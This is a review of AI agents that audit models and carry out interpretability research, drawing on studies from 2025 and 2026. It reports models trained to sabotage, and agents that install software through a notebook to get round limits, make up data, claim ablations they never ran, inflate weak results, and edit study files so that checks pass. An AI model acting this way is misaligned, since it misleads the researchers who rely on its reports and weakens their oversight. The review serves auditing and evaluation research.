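This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some are partly invented. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

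The same kind of tool therefore helped in the auditing game but made no difference in the CHIVE test. One likely reason is that the agent in the game has to think of the right hypothesis, and a description with the right theme may be enough to suggest it. In the CHIVE test, the agent already has a hypothesis and has to decide whether it is correct, and a vague description is much less useful for that.

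Another possible reason is that planted behaviour is easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out, so agents that succeed in an auditing game may still fail to find it.

### Audits of frontier models

Anthropic already uses agents to help audit its own models. In the 2025 audit of Claude 4, a red-teaming agent held hundreds of test conversations in parallel. In a separate test, this agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

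In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a later version of this process on variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three variants to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

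The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged it, but the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts show sabotage and score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.08, which is easy to miss when the harmless models also misbehave in minor ways, as they did here. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

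Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to check the training data. They found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

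Other conclusions are harder to check. Karvonen and colleagues discuss case studies from Anthropic's published safety assessments, including one in which Anthropic claimed that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, and reading activations provides limited evidence of that. Most of these case studies also don't report what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

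## Can agents carry out a whole interpretability study?

Agents can do most of the practical work. Given a research question, they can write the code, run the experiments and produce a report, often with little help. They are much worse at judging what their results show and when to give up on an approach. Readers also can't fully trust their reports, because agents sometimes describe experiments that their code never ran.

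In most of the tests described so far, people chose what to study and what form the answer should take. In a whole study, the agent makes many of those choices itself, and there is often no correct answer to compare its report with.

### Goodfire's experience

In *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), three members of the interpretability company Goodfire describe several months of running experiments with agents. This is the company's account of its own practice, not a controlled test, so it doesn't show how often the agents succeeded. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in such agents, since it now sells one called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

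Goodfire found that running experiments makes different demands on an agent than developing software does. An agent adding a feature to a program can keep working until the program's tests pass. Experiments have no such test, so the agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is finished and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. The agent also lacks much of the context. A program's code usually contains most of what a developer needs to know, but researchers may have discussed an earlier failure only in a chat thread.

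The most useful tool was a live notebook, a document that runs code in small pieces and keeps everything it has loaded in memory. If an agent spends five minutes loading a model and then makes a typo in the next step, it can rerun only that step, whereas with a script it would have to load the model again. The notebook also keeps the code, results and notes together, which makes the work easier for a person to check. But it created a security problem, because agents that weren't allowed to install software in the usual way found they could install it through the notebook.

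Goodfire's agent, Scribe, had some successes. The team gave it Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, with a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it found responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, and the Evo 2 preprint had already reported the same feature. Like Anthropic in its auditing game, Goodfire found it useful to run several agents on one open question.

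The agents' mistakes were mostly on the side of optimism:

- **Shortcutting.** An agent that couldn't download a dataset made up data showing the trend it expected.
- **P-hacking.** An agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). Others emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
- **"Eureka"-ing.** An agent got 100% accuracy because of a bug and accepted the result.

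Goodfire had other models review the agents' work, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. People still had to check the results, which limited how many experiments the company could use.

### When the report doesn't match the code

An agent's report can have more serious problems than optimism. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Tan's talk about early work on checking research agents, describes one that claimed to have run ablation studies when its code contained none. Without an ablation, the agent may have had only a correlation. Readers could not have discovered that the ablations were missing from the report alone.

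Tan also describes a study in which the agent did write a validation step, but the step only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had received. Every component on the list would pass, whether or not the model used it.

Tan and his collaborators later examined 30 studies in detail. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, give several examples of agents drawing conclusions that their own results didn't support:

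- An agent studying the Mary-and-John task reported that its results strongly supported its hypothesis. But its circuit, running alone, kept −4.2% of the model's normal preference for the right name. A good circuit would keep close to 100%, and a negative figure means that the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name.
- An agent studying how a model handles unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit. Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.
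- An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72.

The acronym agent's shortcut made its result look slightly worse, so it was probably careless and not trying to impress anyone.

### How MechEvalAgent checks a study

Bai and colleagues found these problems with MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that runs on Claude Code and inspects a study's plan, code and data as well as its report. In ten of the 30 studies, an agent tried to replicate known findings. In another ten, an agent tried to answer open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

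MechEvalAgent works through a list of yes-or-no checks in three areas:

1. **Coherence.** It checks that the code follows the plan and that the results support the conclusions. If an agent did the study, it also checks whether the agent followed its instructions.
2. **Reproducibility.** It runs the code, then has a fresh session repeat the study from the plan and code without seeing the report. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%.
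3. **Generalisability.** It tests whether the finding also holds for a new model or a new example, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

Hiding the report prevents the new session from copying the conclusions, although the model could still remember a well-known finding from its training.

The table shows how often the 30 studies failed each of the five consistency checks. The last figure is calculated from the paper's average for all five.

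| Check | Studies that failed |
|---|---|
| Reports error bars or another measure of uncertainty | 80% |
| Code follows the plan | 23.3% |
| Gives reasons for its choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| Effects are large enough to matter | 6.7% |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3.3% |

All 20 of the agents' studies failed to report uncertainty properly, compared with four of the ten human projects. Outright contradictions were rare, and the 3.3% figure represents a single study, on the Mary-and-John task.

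Overall failure rates were higher, with 80% of the studies failing at least one coherence check and over 90% failing at least one reproducibility check. But a failed check doesn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong or impossible to reproduce. MechEvalAgent assessed each study three times and counted a failure in any one assessment. The reproducibility checks also penalise repeated or unnecessary code, which doesn't change the result. Missing measures of uncertainty alone could account for the 80% coherence failure rate.

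The agents' studies passed about 75% of the checks and the human projects passed 79%, but this doesn't show that the agents are nearly as good at research. The checks don't measure whether a finding is new or important. The agents were also told to organise their work in MechEvalAgent's format, while the human researchers had written much larger projects for other purposes.

The generalisability test is the weakest of the three. The evaluator has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or example, and one success is enough to pass. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't show that a finding will hold elsewhere.

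### Measured results from newer agents

Agents from 2026 are sometimes close to human experts on narrow research tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* gives agents 131,072 features to search. The best agent score for separating texts about the target concept from other texts was 92.9, by Kimi K3, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Agents were further behind at steering the model towards the concept, where the best score was 31.5, by Grok 4.6, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

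The steering gap may make the agents look weaker than they are. While searching, the agents could measure which texts activated a feature, but they had no tool for steering the model with it. Some of the experts' features came from a public collection of features already used for steering. But the benchmark's analysis found that agents often misread their own measurements, which a steering tool wouldn't fix.

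*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) tested agents on larger pieces of research. Its system, also called Mechanist, has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, checking the results and deciding what to revise. The system was given the main claim from each of 16 recent papers, without access to the paper or its code, and had to design and run experiments to test the claim. Three human experts scored the work, and the average scores were 87% for use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for carrying out the experiments and 87% for analysing the results. These were about 9% to 13% higher than the scores for Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8.

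These scores measure how sound the experiments were. They don't show that Mechanist could have discovered the claims itself, because it was told what it was supposed to find. The test would have been harder if it had included some false claims, because an agent with the optimism Goodfire describes might have found support for those too.

### What Mechanist's creators say it discovered

Wang and colleagues also report four discoveries by Mechanist, this time running on Claude Opus 4.7. These are the team's own account of what its system achieved, unlike the 16 tests.

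One of Mechanist's discoveries is that, in the small language model Pythia-1B, one attention head matters for questions about what someone believes and three others matter for questions about the facts. For example, a prompt may say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. The model may then be asked where James thinks the final is, or where it actually is.

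| Heads removed | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| The "belief" head | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The three "fact" heads | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Removing random heads changed little, so this is good causal evidence that these heads affect the answers. It is weaker evidence that they have anything to do with beliefs. The same pattern could appear if the first head copies a city from the prompt and the other three suppress that copying. Removing the copying head would then make the model answer "Los Angeles" less often. Removing the other three would make it answer "Los Angeles" to both questions, which is correct only for the question about James's belief. One could test this with prompts that mention the wrong city without saying that anyone believes it.

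Wang and colleagues say that Mechanist can work without people, but they recommend that people set the goals and decide how to evaluate the results.

Individual researchers have reported similar experiments. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes how Claude changed the design of a sparse autoencoder. The researcher found the idea plausible, but the results on real language models were mixed.

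### Two papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder test by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The first was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer matches the model's assumptions. Neither question is purely about interpretability, but both led the agents to examine a model's internals.

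Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that the team had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Their initial hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

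The agent working on tables tried six ways of using the model's internals to detect a change. None of them worked, and it concluded that the internals offered no advantage. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap", since six failures are weak evidence about the methods it hadn't tried.

A copy of the agent, acting as a reviewer, had made the same objection. Across 15 rounds of review, these reviewers never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to change the research itself. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

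The agents did not hide or misrepresent their results, and they dropped positive claims that failed further tests. This is the opposite of the optimism Goodfire saw in 2025. Newer models may be more honest about failure, or the constant reviews may have made these agents cautious, but the study can't separate these explanations.

Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an agent had written both. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, almost all the same problems appeared.

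### Who checks the checker?

Tan argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate some of the checking, because agents produce studies faster than people can review them. But a checking agent can make mistakes too, and he acknowledges that his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Adding another agent to check it wouldn't solve the problem, because that agent would need checking too.

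Bai and colleagues compared MechEvalAgent with three human experts who used the same checklist. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on more than 80% of the checks. The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of those plus 51 that the experts had missed.

The overlap between the failures MechEvalAgent found and those the experts found gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the experts' failures and 118 failures in total. If it also found 77% of all the failures that exist, there are about 153, of which both missed about 15. The real number could be higher, because subtle mistakes are hard for both people and agents to see. Some of the 118 may also not be real failures. For example, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed only 30% to 40% of the time on repeated code.

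The experts are not an independent standard either, because they were authors of the paper. Only one of them reviewed each study, spending 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's study and about an hour for a human project.

MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files so the study would pass, even though it was told not to. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the edits, but it still tended to choose "pass" when a check was ambiguous.

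Human review can settle some disagreements, especially about whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. In a study of multilingual instructions, MechEvalAgent missed that a figure presented as an average came from the translation task alone, but an expert noticed. But people make mistakes when they don't read the code closely. An expert criticised another agent for switching models without a reason, when the code showed that it switched only because the original model had failed to load.

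People can't settle every question, because they disagree about the standards. Tan says even human reviewers differ on what it means for a finding to generalise. It could mean that the same method works on another task or that the same mechanism exists in another model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

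Researchers could test a checker on studies whose quality is already known, as auditing games test an auditor on models with a known secret. They could plant errors in sound studies, such as a reported ablation that was never run, and count how many the checker finds. They would also need to include good studies. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the copies of the agent acting as reviewers never accepted a draft of either bad paper, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

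Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes judging explanations by their usefulness. An agent would explain a model's decision to an expert, such as a doctor, who could point out a mistake. The agent would then find the components responsible, permanently edit the model and check for side effects. An explanation would count as good if it helped the expert notice errors and the resulting edit fixed them.

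This would give the agent a practical test, but experts can be wrong too. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the expert has the agent edit the model to give more weight to jet lag. Breathlessness after a long flight can also mean a blood clot in the lung, so the edit could satisfy the expert and still make the model more dangerous.
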